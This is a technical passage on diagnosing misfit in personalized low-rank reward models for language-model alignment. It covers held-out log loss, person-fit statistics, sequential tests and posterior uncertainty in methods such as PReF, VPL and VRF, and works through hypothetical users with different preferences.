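A model with a lower held-out likelihood than one that always predicts 50% is confidently wrong too often. Here, this happens when anyone else's weights are used to predict B's or C's answers. It can also happen with a user's own weights if they were fit to very few answers.

#### Own weights against the population model

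When a user's own weights predict held-out choices worse than the population model does, it is usually because there is too little data. If the model is right, fitting K weights on m comparisons adds about K/(2m) to the expected held-out log loss when m is large, and typically more when m is small. As m grows, the expected loss from A's own weights falls to 0.071 below the population model's. Fitting two weights adds about 1/m, so A needs at least 14 fitted comparisons before A's own weights predict better than the population model. With eight base functions and the same long-run advantage, A would need 56.

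Misfit can also cause the loss, but only if the population model represents something that the permitted weights cannot. For example, a developer may have fitted the population model to the whole embedding, so that it rewards sources a little. If the population model is one of the permitted combinations, the user's own weights cannot do worse given enough comparisons. To separate the two causes, the developer can refit with half the comparisons. This roughly doubles the loss due to estimation error but leaves the loss due to misfit about the same.

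A user's own weights can beat the population model even when the basis doesn't fit that user. B's weights beat it by 0.217, but only because they are zero, so the model doesn't predict that B shares the majority's tastes.

#### Own weights against another user's

This comparison shows whether the fit has captured anything specific to the user. The developer should average over many other users, since any single one could be very similar or very different. Eldagla and colleagues took the difference as the gain from personalization and found it was about zero on two real datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment. A user with average tastes would also show no gain, so the lack of a gain isn't evidence of misfit.

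#### Own weights against a richer model

If a richer model predicts the held-out answers better, the user has a stable pattern of preferences that the fitted weights miss. Given enough data to fit the weights, better prediction is direct evidence of misfit, and the comparison is the only row of the table that separates B from C. A tie is much weaker evidence of a good fit, because the richer model may lack the relevant feature or have too few answers to learn its weight. It helps to build the richer model by adding terms to the existing basis and penalizing only the added weights, so that it stays close to the original when there is no useful pattern to learn.

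Using several richer models can also locate the misfit:

- If signed weights on the same base functions already do better, the constraint on the weights is at fault. This is A's situation under LoRe, where the log loss falls from 0.471 to 0.387.
- If the gain appears only with a linear function of the whole embedding, the preference lies outside the reward span.
- If it appears only with a model that reads the responses themselves, or combines features nonlinearly, the preference is not linear in the embedding.

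Accuracy would not reveal A's problem under LoRe. The weights (1, 0) and (2, 1) predict the same choice in every comparison, so both are right 84% of the time. Only the log loss shows that one of them is underconfident.

### How many held-out comparisons are needed

An accuracy of p measured on n comparisons has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). In the PRISM test data that Eldagla and colleagues used, the median user had 15 held-out comparisons, and no user had more than 32. At 60% accuracy, the standard error with 15 comparisons is 12.6 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 35% to 85%. Reducing the standard error to 2.5 points would take 384 comparisons, far more than most people will answer.

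Averaging over users gives a precise score, but only for the average user. Across all 15,754 held-out comparisons in that test, its standard error would be about 0.4 points. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tested reward models on preferences tailored to individuals, with one question per user, and the best model reached 75.94%. A model could get a score like this by being right about every user three quarters of the time, or by always being right about three quarters of the users and always wrong about the rest.

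#### Paired differences

A developer who wants to compare two models needs less data than these standard errors suggest. For each held-out comparison i, let

dᵢ = (log loss of model 1 on answer i) − (log loss of model 2 on answer i).

The average of the dᵢ has a standard error of s/√n, where s is their standard deviation. Both models tend to give an unexpected answer a low probability, so much of the noise cancels in the difference.

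For A, the difference in log loss between the population model and A's own weights averages 0.071, with a standard deviation of 0.35. The average reaches two standard errors after about 97 held-out comparisons. The developer would need about 390 if they treated the two log losses as coming from separate samples. B's misfit takes only 16 comparisons to detect by the same standard, because the difference between B's own weights and the richer model averages 0.328, with a standard deviation of 0.65. These counts exclude the comparisons needed to fit the models.

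With so few answers, one confident mistake can decide the result, because log loss has no upper limit. The developer can look for this in the differences on individual answers, or limit it by restricting every model's predictions to between 1% and 99%, which caps the loss per answer at 4.6. If several comparisons come from one conversation, the developer should average within conversations before computing the standard error.

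#### Cross-validation for one user

When a user has made only 20 comparisons, the developer can hardly spare half of them for testing. In cross-validation, the developer divides the prompts into, say, five groups, fits the weights on four, tests them on the fifth, and repeats this until each group has been the test set once, so all 20 answers count toward the score. The 20 results are not independent, however, because any two fits share three quarters of their data, so the usual standard error can be too small.

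Leave-one-out cross-validation, which holds out a single comparison each time, can be very misleading for an individual user. Suppose again that B answers one comparison of each of the eight kinds. In four of them the same response is both more concise and more formal, and B picks that response twice. If one of those two picks is held out, the other three comparisons contain one pick for the concise, formal response and two against it, so the refitted model gives B's held-out answer a probability of 1/3. The same happens for every other comparison, so the model gets all eight answers wrong, with a log loss of 1.10, although its weights on the full data are (0, 0). Such errors mostly average out over many users, but a developer judging one person should hold out larger groups of comparisons, repeat the division several times, and compare all the models on the same groups.

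### The person-fit statistic l_z

Educational testing has a similar problem. A model describes most test takers well, and examiners want to find those it doesn't. *Appropriateness Measurement with Polychotomous Item Response Models and Standardized Indices* (Drasgow, Levine and Williams, 1984) gives examples such as a person who copies from a much brighter neighbor, or one who marks a block of answers one line off. In the paper's models, the chance of a right answer depends on the test taker's ability and the question's difficulty.

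The obvious index is the log-likelihood of a person's answers, but its normal level varies with ability. On a verbal section of the SAT, Drasgow and colleagues found averages of about −36 for the weakest test takers and −42 for somewhat stronger ones. They therefore subtracted the log-likelihood that the model itself expects and divided by its standard deviation. For yes/no answers this gives

l_z = Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ) ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)) / √(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) [ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ))]²).

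A large negative l_z means that a person's answers are less likely than expected if the model were right. If l_z has a standard normal distribution, a cut-off of −1.645 flags 5% of people whom the model fits.

For user B, every pᵢ is 0.5 and every log-odds term is ln(1) = 0, so the numerator and denominator of l_z are both zero and l_z is undefined. No formula based on the likelihood alone could avoid this, because a model that always predicts 50% gives every possible sequence of answers the same likelihood, so no sequence can be less likely than expected.

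l_z also doesn't work for other users of a low-rank reward model when it is computed on the comparisons used for fitting. The log-odds of a prediction is the fitted reward gap ηᵢ, so the numerator of l_z is Σ (yᵢ − p̂ᵢ)ηᵢ. This is the term g from the analysis of the deviance, which an unpenalized fit sets to zero. Exams don't have this problem because examiners estimate the difficulties beforehand from other people's answers. Fitting a person's ability then doesn't remove errors that depend on difficulty, such as missing easy questions while solving hard ones.

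Psychometricians have also derived a correction for when ability is estimated from the same answers used to compute the statistic. *Simplicity Above Elegance* (Sinharay, 2026) gives a short form of this correction, which subtracts the part of the variance that is lost by estimating ability. The score test's variance V includes the same kind of subtraction. For a reward model with unpenalized weights, the subtraction removes the entire variance, so the corrected statistic is 0/0.

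The developer can compute l_z on held-out comparisons instead, but it still can't separate B from C. If B's fitted weights happen to be (0.4, −0.5), the expected l_z after 15 held-out comparisons is about −1.3, because these meaningless weights make the predictions overconfident. With the population model's weights it is −3.2, well past the cut-off. C's expected values match B's in both cases. Survey researchers use l_z to find people like C, and *Careless responding detection revisited* treats large negative values as a sign of inattentive answers. On held-out data, l_z can therefore show that a set of weights describes someone badly, but not whether a different basis would help.

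### Screening thousands of users

A test with a 5% false positive rate applied to 10,000 users flags about 500 of them even if the model can represent everyone. Suppose the model cannot represent 200 of the users and the test finds 160 of these. It will also flag about 490 of the other 9,800, so about three in four flagged users are false positives.

Ranking users by held-out accuracy has the same problem. Suppose the model's true accuracy were 60% for each of the 1,029 PRISM users in that test, and each user had 15 held-out comparisons. By chance alone, the model would predict five or fewer comparisons correctly for about 35 users, and 13 or more for about 28. The lowest-ranked users would look like a group whose preferences the model represents badly, even though its true accuracy was the same for everyone.

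Dividing the 5% significance level by the number of users keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. With 10,000 users, this raises the z-score required by the two-sided score test to 4.56. B's expected score for the sources direction then takes 36 comparisons to reach the threshold instead of 7. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged users. It sorts the P-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k at which the P-value is no more than 0.05k/10,000, and flags the first k users. If it flags 200 users, the cut-off is 0.001, which B's expected score reaches after 19 comparisons. Benjamini-Hochberg seems the better choice if flagged users are only asked a few more questions.

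Strict cut-offs also require accurate P-values far out in the tail, where small samples are least reliable. *Efficient Corrections for Standardized Person-Fit Statistics* (Gorney, Sinharay and Eckerly, 2024) describes two errors in the person-fit statistic l_z. Estimating a person's ability reduces the variance of l_z below 1, so the test misses some misfitting people. Having few questions skews the distribution toward negative values, so the test flags too many people. Together, these errors make the test flag too few people at ordinary significance levels and too many at strict ones.

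In Sinharay's simulations with 12 questions, a widely used corrected version flagged 1.6% of normal test takers at a nominal level of 1%. Dropping an unnecessary adjustment to the mean reduced this to 1.2%. For a reward model, the developer can check the false-alarm rate by simulating answers from each user's fitted weights and running the whole procedure, including the refitting, on those answers.

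### Checking after every answer

A developer will want to check each user of a deployed system as their comparisons come in, but repeating an ordinary test after each comparison raises its false alarm rate. With normally distributed scores, a 5% test run after each of 20 comparisons wrongly flags about 25% of the users whom the model fits.

Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan (2019), in *Universal Inference*, proposed a likelihood-ratio test that can be adapted to repeated checking. In its basic form, the developer divides the user's comparisons into two parts, D₁ and D₀, fits the richer model on D₁, and computes

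U = (likelihood of the D₀ answers under the richer model) / (their likelihood under the permitted weights that fit D₀ best).

The test rejects the basis at the 5% level if U exceeds 1/0.05 = 20. Suppose that some permitted weights are correct. The richer model is fixed before the D₀ answers come in, so the average of its likelihood divided by that of the correct weights is a sum of the richer model's own probabilities, which is at most 1. By Markov's inequality, this ratio exceeds 20 at most 5% of the time. U is no larger than the ratio, because the best-fitting permitted weights have at least as high a likelihood as the correct ones, so U also exceeds 20 at most 5% of the time.

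This comparison differs from the earlier one with a richer model because it fits the permitted weights to the same answers used to compare the two models. Rejection therefore can't be due to a poor estimate of those weights from too little data. The guarantee also holds at any sample size and for constrained weights like LoRe's, where the usual chi-square approximation can fail when the best weights lie on the edge of the permitted set. The developer must leave out any penalty when fitting the denominator, or the denominator may be too small.

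The guarantee reduces the test's power. Strieder and Drton (2022), in *On the choice of the splitting ratio for the split likelihood ratio*, note that the cut-off can be very conservative and study how to divide the data to limit the loss. For B, with a richer model of three weights and an even split, a rough calculation shows that the expected log of U reaches ln 20 after 34 comparisons, 17 in each half. The score test for the sources direction needs 7 in total.

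In the sequential version, the richer model predicts each answer using only the earlier ones, and is refitted after the answer arrives. The test uses a ratio whose numerator is the product of the probabilities the richer model gave to the actual answers. The denominator is the likelihood of all the answers so far under the permitted weights that fit them best. If the basis can represent the user, the chance that this ratio ever exceeds 20 is at most 5%, however often the developer checks it. This bound still holds if the developer uses earlier answers to choose the next question.

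Suppose the richer model already has the right weight for sources. Each time B picks the better-sourced response, the likelihood ratio against a 50% prediction grows by a factor of 0.881/0.5 = 1.76, and each exception multiplies it by 0.24. After 14 such picks in 16 comparisons, the ratio is about 157. Fitting the two permitted weights in hindsight typically reduces it by a factor of two or three, which leaves it well above the cut-off of 20. If the model had to learn the weight for sources from B's own answers, this would take longer. To screen 10,000 users with at most a 5% chance of any false alarm, the developer would raise the cut-off to 200,000, which would require about 28 more answers from B.

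A developer may only want to know which of two models predicts a user better, without assuming that either is correct. In *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, Choe and Ramdas (2021) construct a confidence interval for the average difference in score that remains valid at every step. Their main results require bounded scores, so the developer would use clipped log loss or the squared error of the predicted probabilities. When they compared FiveThirtyEight's forecasts with those of Las Vegas bookmakers on 25,165 baseball games, the interval consistently showed the bookmakers ahead only after about 10,000 games. No user will answer that many comparisons, so for individuals the method can only detect large differences, such as the one between B's own weights and a model that includes sources.

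## Uncertainty about the user's weights, and why it can miss misfit

Score tests require a direction to test, and held-out tests use up answers that could have gone into the fit. Some personalized reward models already compute how uncertain the user's weights are, which requires neither a direction nor held-out answers. But this uncertainty can miss misfit because it shrinks as comparisons accumulate, whether or not the basis can represent the user.

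### The confidence set in PReF

PReF measures uncertainty by how sharply the fit gets worse as the weights move away from the best ones. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the penalized loss, gives this curvature. With vᵢ = p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ) and a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖², it is

H = Σ vᵢΔᵢΔᵢᵀ + λI.

The confidence set contains all weights w for which

(w − ŵ)ᵀ H (w − ŵ) ≤ ζ².

Shenfeld and colleagues show that, with a suitable radius ζ, the set contains the user's true weights after every comparison with probability at least 1 − δ. The set shrinks as comparisons accumulate because the radius grows only logarithmically with their number, while H grows roughly linearly. Their bound on ζ grows exponentially with K, which makes the set too large to be a useful measure of uncertainty, so they use only its shape, to choose the next question. For practical error bars, a developer can use the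 square roots of the diagonal entries of H⁻¹ as standard errors.

The guarantee assumes that the user has true weights. User B has none, but the developer can compute the set for B anyway.

For B, the fitted weights are close to (0, 0), so every vᵢ is about 1/4. The entries of Δᵢ are +1 or −1, and the off-diagonal terms of H cancel on average. Without a penalty, H is therefore about (n/4)I, and the standard error of each weight is 2/√n. For A, with weights of (2, 1), the same calculation gives 3.69/√n.

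| User | Long-run weights | Standard error, 20 comparisons | 100 comparisons | 500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| B | (0, 0) | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.09 |

After 100 comparisons, the model estimates with little uncertainty that B cares about neither feature. That is correct, but the uncertainty in the model's predictions also shrinks. When one response is both more concise and more formal, the 95% interval for the probability that B prefers it runs from about 37% to 63%. The actual probability is 88% if that response also has more sources and 12% if it has fewer, so it is outside the interval in both cases.

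The table also shows that the standard errors are smaller for B's weights than for A's, even though the model represents A perfectly. An answer is most informative about the weights when the model predicts 50%, and it always predicts 50% for B. A developer who flagged the users with the largest standard errors would flag A first.

B and C have the same standard errors because the answers affect H only through the fitted weights, as with the deviance. Under LoRe's constraint, B's fitted weights are (0.5, 0.5), and after 100 comparisons each has a standard error of about 0.14. The estimate therefore looks precise, but its implication that B values concision and formality equally is not even partly true.

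Something like this may have happened when Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on volunteers, using base functions learned from simulated users. Some volunteers chose the personalized response almost every time, while others were nearly indifferent between it and the standard one. The researchers suggest that their features, which covered only a few attributes, may have missed what some people cared about. If so, these people's weights were probably near zero, and their confidence sets may well have been smaller than average.

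### What happens to a posterior when the model is wrong

A Bayesian developer starts with a prior distribution over the weights and updates it with the user's answers to get a posterior. If the model is right, the posterior narrows around the true weights. Otherwise, it generally narrows around w*, the permitted weights with the lowest expected log loss. With signed weights, w* for B is (0, 0).

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) showed that, under suitable conditions, this posterior approaches a normal distribution with covariance V⁻¹/n, where V is the average curvature per comparison at w* (as restated in *Variational bagging*, 2025). This matches the PReF calculation, since H is about nV when n is large. The covariance does not measure how far w* is from the user's actual preferences.

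The width can be wrong too. If the developer collected many samples of n comparisons from the same user and fitted each one, the fitted weights would scatter around w* with covariance

V⁻¹JV⁻¹/n,

where J is the covariance of the slope that a single comparison contributes, (yᵢ − pᵢ)Δᵢ. Statisticians call this the sandwich variance, because J sits between two copies of V⁻¹. If the model is right, J equals V and the formula reduces to V⁻¹/n. If it is wrong, the ordinary variance can be larger than the sandwich variance, smaller or equal to it, as *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) notes.

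The sandwich variance corrects the error bars around w* but does not change w*. It also suggests a test of the model. White's information matrix test (1982) compares estimates of J and V and rejects the model if they differ by more than chance would explain.

Neither the repair nor the test helps with B. Every prediction is 50%, so (yᵢ − pᵢ)² is 1/4 whatever B answers, and J equals V exactly. The sandwich standard error is again 2/√n.

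This isn't a peculiarity of weights at zero. For any yes/no answer,

(yᵢ − p̂ᵢ)² − p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ) = (1 − 2p̂ᵢ)(yᵢ − p̂ᵢ).

White's test multiplies this quantity by products of the entries of Δᵢ and adds up the results. It is therefore a score test in which each direction dᵢ is (1 − 2p̂ᵢ) times a product of two base reward differences. These directions can reveal that a base function's effect isn't linear, as when someone likes short answers but dislikes very short ones. However, they contain no information from outside the basis.

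When formality is a proxy for sources, B's fitted weights are (0, 0.80), and the test still detects no misfit. Among comparisons with the same differences in concision and formality, B picks the first response exactly as often as the model predicts, and the errors depend only on sources.

The sandwich variance does increase for B if the developer groups related comparisons and sums their slopes before estimating J. Suppose B answers 50 pairs and then reworded versions of those pairs that have the same differences in all three qualities. B's two errors on a pair tend to have the same sign, so the standard error rises from 0.20 to about 0.25. C's errors are independent, so C's standard error stays at 0.20. But with fewer comparisons, the estimate of J for a single user is very noisy.

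### Encoders that learn the uncertainty

Variational preference learning (VPL) estimates the uncertainty with a neural network instead of a formula. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) trains an encoder that takes a user's comparisons and returns the mean and variance of a normal distribution over a hidden vector z. A second network, the decoder, takes z, a prompt and a response and returns a reward. VPL is not strictly a low-rank model, because the decoder need not be a weighted sum of base functions, but z has the same role as the user weights.

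The developers train both networks together to maximize

E[log p(answers | z)] − β · KL(q(z) ‖ N(0, I)),

where q(z) is the encoder's distribution for a user. The first term improves when z helps to predict the user's answers. The second is a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far q(z) is from a standard normal prior. For a new user, the encoder produces q(z) in one pass, with no fitting.

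If the encoder approximates the model's posterior well, it has the problem described above, and q(z) narrows around the best available z. If it approximates the posterior badly, its variance for an unusual user could be almost anything, because it was trained only on the training users' comparisons.

Poddar and colleagues tested the encoder with noisy users by reversing some of its input answers. VPL still predicted preferences better than a single reward model when they reversed 25% of the answers. At 50%, where the answers carry no more information than C's coin tosses, it was about as accurate as the single model. That is a sensible fallback, but the test measured accuracy, not whether the variance rose. Poddar and colleagues also hope that a model could refuse to answer when its uncertainty cannot be reduced. This wouldn't protect B, whose answers reduce the uncertainty as readily as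 other users' answers do.

#### Posterior collapse

A variational encoder can also fail for all users through posterior collapse, in which it returns the prior (mean 0, variance 1) for every user and the decoder learns to ignore z. Training can converge to this solution because the KL penalty is zero and the decoder can still predict much of the data from the prompt and responses alone.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found this collapse in VPL. Each of their simulated users judged responses by one of four qualities, such as honesty or helpfulness. They counted active units, the coordinates of z whose mean varies noticeably between users. With two Llama models and three values of β, VPL had no active units in any of the six settings. Its accuracy was about 57%, the same as a single reward model's.

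VPL does not always collapse. Poddar and colleagues, using the older and smaller GPT-2, had reported 61.5% accuracy for VPL on a dataset with the same four user types, against 53.5% for a single reward model. But active units don't guarantee useful personalization. In one setting with only two user types, Kim and Kim found that 88% of VPL's units were active, yet its accuracy was 62.4%, compared with 62.3% for a single reward model.

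After a collapse, the reported uncertainty is high for every user and never falls. A developer who reads only the variances could conclude that every user needs to answer more questions, even though more answers would change nothing.

Kim and Kim's diagnostic is to reverse every answer a user gave and run the encoder again. In a working encoder, the mean changes sign and the variance stays the same, while in a collapsed one neither changes. Logistic regression with signed weights behaves like the working encoder, because reversing the answers turns ŵ into −ŵ and leaves H unchanged.

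The remedy, swap-guided preference learning, adds a loss that rewards this mirrored behavior, a more flexible posterior, and a decoder that adjusts how much it relies on z. With four user types, it raised accuracy to about 62% and kept at least 77% of the units active. But the swap test checks the encoder, not whether the model can represent the user's preferences. B's and C's weights are both near zero before and after the swap, so the test can't distinguish the two users.

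### Variational Reward Factorization

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) combines an encoder like VPL's with base reward functions like LoRe's. Three parts of the method, VRF, deal with uncertainty, and each discards information that could have revealed misfit.

#### Combining the comparisons

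A small network turns each comparison into a normal distribution with mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ² in each of 64 dimensions. VRF then multiplies these distributions together. In each dimension, the product has

σ_u² = 1 / Σ σᵢ⁻² and μ_u = σ_u² · Σ μᵢσᵢ⁻².

Every comparison adds precision, so σ_u can only fall. If all the σᵢ are equal, it falls in proportion to 1/√n, as in PReF. The variance has no term for disagreement between comparisons. For example, two comparisons with means of 1 and −1 and variances of 1 combine to a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.5, the same result as two comparisons with means of 0 and variances of 1.

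Lee and colleagues want uncertainty to reflect varied tastes as well as scarce data. In their example, two users have ten comparisons each, and σ_u is higher for the user whose choices spread over five styles than for the one whose choices concentrate on two. By the formula, that difference must come from the variances the network gave to individual comparisons, not from the spread between the comparisons. The network could have learned to give unfamiliar comparisons a high variance, but training doesn't require it to.

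#### Matching the user to the bases

VRF also represents each base reward function k by a normal distribution, with mean μ_k and standard deviations σ_k, in the same 64-dimensional space. It measures how far the user is from each one by the squared Wasserstein distance,

W_k² = (‖μ_u − μ_k‖² + ‖σ_u − σ_k‖²) / 64,

and sets the user's weights in proportion to exp(−W_k²/τ), where τ is a constant. The weights are positive and sum to one, as in LoRe.

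Adding the same amount to every squared distance leaves these weights unchanged. For simplicity, suppose the space has the example's three axes, the two bases are at (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), all the distributions are equally wide, and we skip the division by 64. A user at the origin has a squared distance of 1 to both bases, and a user at (0, 0, 2), where B belongs, has a squared distance of 5 to both. Both users get weights of (0.5, 0.5), so the weights don't show that B is farther from the bases.

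#### Softening the predictions

VRF makes its predictions less confident when the base functions disagree about a comparison. If Δφ_k is the reward difference according to base function k, the mean and variance of the difference are

m = Σ w_kΔφ_k and s² = Σ w_k(Δφ_k − m)²,

and the predicted probability is σ(m / √(1 + πs²/8)). Training on these probabilities gives what Lee and colleagues call a variance-attenuated loss, because comparisons with a high variance tend to change the model less.

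This variance depends on the weights and the comparison but not directly on how well the data determine the weights. It doesn't change the predictions for B, whose weights are (0.5, 0.5). When the base functions agree, s² is zero, and when they disagree, m is zero, so the prediction is 50% whatever the variance is. B's log loss therefore stays at 0.753.

### How well calibrated VRF is

Lee and colleagues measured calibration by the expected calibration error, sorting predictions into ten bins by predicted probability and averaging the gap between predicted and observed frequencies. They compared VRF with a single Bradley-Terry reward model shared by all users. They used PRISM, human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR), and simulated users whose preferences mix ten existing reward models (PersonalLLM).

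| Dataset | Calibration error, single model | Calibration error, VRF | Log loss, single model | Log loss, VRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse users | 0.0162 | 0.0099 | 0.258 | 0.175 |
| PRISM | 0.0844 | 0.0269 | 0.686 | 0.635 |
| TL;DR, 100 training comparisons per user | 0.1353 | 0.0761 | 0.757 | 0.686 |
| TL;DR, 150 training comparisons per user | 0.1155 | 0.1216 | 0.728 | 0.720 |

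VRF improves on the single model by a large margin on PRISM. On TL;DR with 150 comparisons, it is slightly worse, though the difference is much smaller than the variation between runs. Its log loss in that setting is also above the 0.693 that always predicting 50% would give. Since the single model doesn't personalize, the comparison can't separate the benefit of handling uncertainty from the benefit of having user weights. LoRe or PReF would have been a more informative baseline.

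Good calibration over a whole population can also hide misfit. Suppose a developer fits equal numbers of users like A and B under LoRe's constraint and pools the predictions of 73%. The responses given this prediction win 84% of the time for A-like users and 50% of the time for B-like users. Because the prediction occurs twice as often for A-like users, the pooled win rate is 72.8%. The model therefore looks well calibrated, although this prediction is underconfident for A-like users and uninformative for B-like users.

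In a second analysis, Lee and colleagues divided the unseen PRISM users into three groups by σ_u, averaged over its 64 dimensions. In all three groups, VRF was more accurate than the other methods they compared. This shows that its advantage doesn't depend on the level of uncertainty about a user's weights. However, the model could still fit a user with low σ_u badly. The groups also partly reflect how many comparisons people gave, since each comparison lowers σ_u.

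Neither analysis tests users outside the span. Lee and colleagues drew their unseen users from the same pools as the training users and did not construct or identify any whose preferences the base functions could not represent. Some PRISM participants may well be such users, but their results are averaged with everyone else's.

### Outlier scores on the weights

A developer could also ask how unusual a user's weights are. If the training users' weights have mean m and covariance S, a natural score is the squared Mahalanobis distance,

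d² = (ŵ − m)ᵀ(S + H⁻¹)⁻¹(ŵ − m).

Including H⁻¹ keeps the score from flagging people just because their weights are still imprecise. Unlike individual weights, the score also stays the same if the developer replaces the basis with an equivalent one. If the training weights are roughly normal, d² has about a chi-square distribution with K degrees of freedom for a typical user. With two base functions, the 5% threshold for d² is 5.99.

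This works for rare users inside the span. Suppose most training users like both concision and formality, and their weights average (1, 1) with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each direction. After 100 comparisons, someone with weights of (−1, −1) scores about 23. The model represents this person exactly, so the flag is a reason to check the estimate and perhaps collect more answers, but not to add a base function.

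B scores about 6.9 in the same population, also above the threshold. But C and anyone else with weights near zero get the same score, so it shows only that indifference to both qualities is unusual in this group. If the training users' tastes instead average (0, 0) with a standard deviation of 1, A's score is about 4.2 and B's is close to 0, which makes B about as typical as a user can be.

With VRF, the developer could use a user's distance from the nearest base distribution in the encoder's space as an outlier score, calculated before the conversion to weights discards that distance. This would work only if the encoder placed outsiders far from the bases. During training, VRF penalizes user distributions that stray from a mixture of the base distributions. Lee and colleagues report that accuracy falls without this penalty, but an encoder that has learned to keep people near the bases may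 also put B there, particularly if nothing in training led it to register sources.

Lee and colleagues found that seen and unseen PRISM users are spread over the bases in similar proportions, and take this as a sign that the bases generalize. An encoder could produce the same pattern by placing users whose preferences the bases cannot represent among ordinary users. A developer could check for this by simulating users with a known preference outside the basis, such as B's, and seeing where the encoder puts them.

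## Telling misfit from noisy, inconsistent or changing answers

A missing base function is only one reason a model might predict a user's answers badly. The user may be answering at random, or choosing between responses they like about equally. Their preferences may be circular, depend on the topic or change over time. The software may have stored some answers incorrectly. New base functions help with only some of these problems, so the developer needs evidence about the cause.

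The table assumes signed weights and uses the numbers of the running example where they apply.

| Cause | Errors of the low-rank model | Held-out log loss | Observation that identifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing feature (B) | Follow a direction outside the basis | 0.693, or 0.365 with the feature added | Same answer to a repeated pair 79% of the time |
| Random answering (C) | No pattern | 0.693 at best, for any model | Same answer 50% of the time, and mistakes on pairs with an obvious winner |
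| Near-ties | No pattern, mostly on close pairs | Near 0.693 on close pairs, lower on others | Ratings of how strong each preference is |
| Circular preferences | Recur on the same pair, but fit no reward function | High for every reward model | All three pairs among three responses, each asked more than once |
| Topic-dependent preferences | Opposite patterns in different topics | Falls if each topic has its own weights | Several comparisons in each topic |
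| Changing preferences | Early and late answers show different patterns | Higher on later answers than on earlier ones | Pairs repeated both soon and long afterwards |
| Recording errors | No pattern if the errors are random | Rises toward 0.693 | Click logs, and pairs with a known answer |

### Asking the same question twice

If a user chooses the first response in a pair with probability p and answers the pair twice, without remembering the first answer, the two answers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². For B, p is either 0.881 or 0.119, so B gives the same answer 79% of the time, and C does so 50% of the time. The low-rank model predicts 50% for both.

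B's expected z-score against 50% reaches 1.96 after 12 repeated pairs, or 24 answers. The score test needs only 7 answers, but unlike repeated pairs, it requires the developer to already suspect that sources are what the model is missing.

The same idea works when the fitted weights aren't zero. Let y and y′ be the two answers to a pair, and p̂ the model's prediction from weights fitted to other comparisons. Because the answers are independent given p, the expected product of the two errors is

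E[(y − p̂)(y′ − p̂)] = (p − p̂)².

The average of this product over many repeated pairs estimates how far the model's probabilities are from the user's. In the example, the average is 0.145 for B and zero for A and C.

Self-agreement also limits the accuracy of any model. Let q be the larger of p and 1 − p. The best possible model always picks the likelier answer and is right with probability q. Since the two answers agree with probability 1 − 2q(1 − q), which equals [1 + (2q − 1)²]/2, an agreement rate of a implies

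best accuracy = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2,

provided that q is the same for every pair. This gives 88% for B and 50% for C. If q varies between pairs, the best accuracy is lower than the formula gives, but never below a. User A is an example, with 76% self-agreement, 86% by the formula and a true limit of 84%.

A similar argument applies to log loss. With 79% self-agreement, a model that predicted every p exactly would have a log loss of at most 0.365. The low-rank model's log loss for B is 0.693, so at least 0.328 of that isn't due to noise.

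Memory and a habit of clicking on one side can both inflate self-agreement. If C remembered and repeated 58% of the earlier answers and guessed the rest, C's self-agreement would also be 79%. Someone who always clicks the response on the left would agree with themselves every time. To reduce the effect of memory, the developer can leave a few days between the two questions. Swapping the order of the responses the second time lowers the self-agreement of someone who always clicks left to 0%.

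### How often people repeat their own judgments

Few studies have directly measured how consistently people judge language-model responses, and those studies are small. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people judge the same pairs of responses again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. They repeated their choice 74% of the time when they had first called one response "much better", and 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better".

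Taken at face value, the 68% agreement rate puts the best possible accuracy between 68% and 80%. The true limit could be higher, because participants could answer "about the same", and switching to that answer didn't count as agreement. The standard error is at least 5 points. Even so, 100% is the wrong target. The paper's reward model correctly predicted 72.8% of the "much better" choices, for which the same calculation gives a limit between 74% and 85%.

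People may be more consistent when they describe responses than when they choose between them. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then rated them again in reverse order. They gave exactly the same rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity and 19 of 24 for similarity of meaning. Matching exactly on a five-point scale is harder than choosing the same response twice, but 24 cases is a very small sample.

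PRISM contains accidental repeats, in which the same person rated near-identical exchanges from 0 to 100. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found 683 such pairs, and the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of them. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The paper also classifies 44 exact repeats, but it selected them from the inconsistent pairs, so they can't be used to estimate how common inconsistency is. Unstable ratings also don't always mean unstable comparisons, because someone who starts rating every response more generously may still rank them the same way.

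Ghafouri and colleagues point out that consistency checks miss people who interpret the question differently. Someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass. In their view, a better question would fix this, whereas a real difference in values may call for personalization. The developer can't tell from a repeated-pair test whether B needs a better question or personalization.

### Near-ties

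A reward gap of 1 produces the same choice probabilities as a gap of 2 with twice the noise. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes this as a general problem for models that estimate both a reward and its variance. Someone who finds two responses equally good therefore looks like someone who isn't paying attention. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that indifference and carelessness are even harder to separate if careless errors are concentrated on similar responses.

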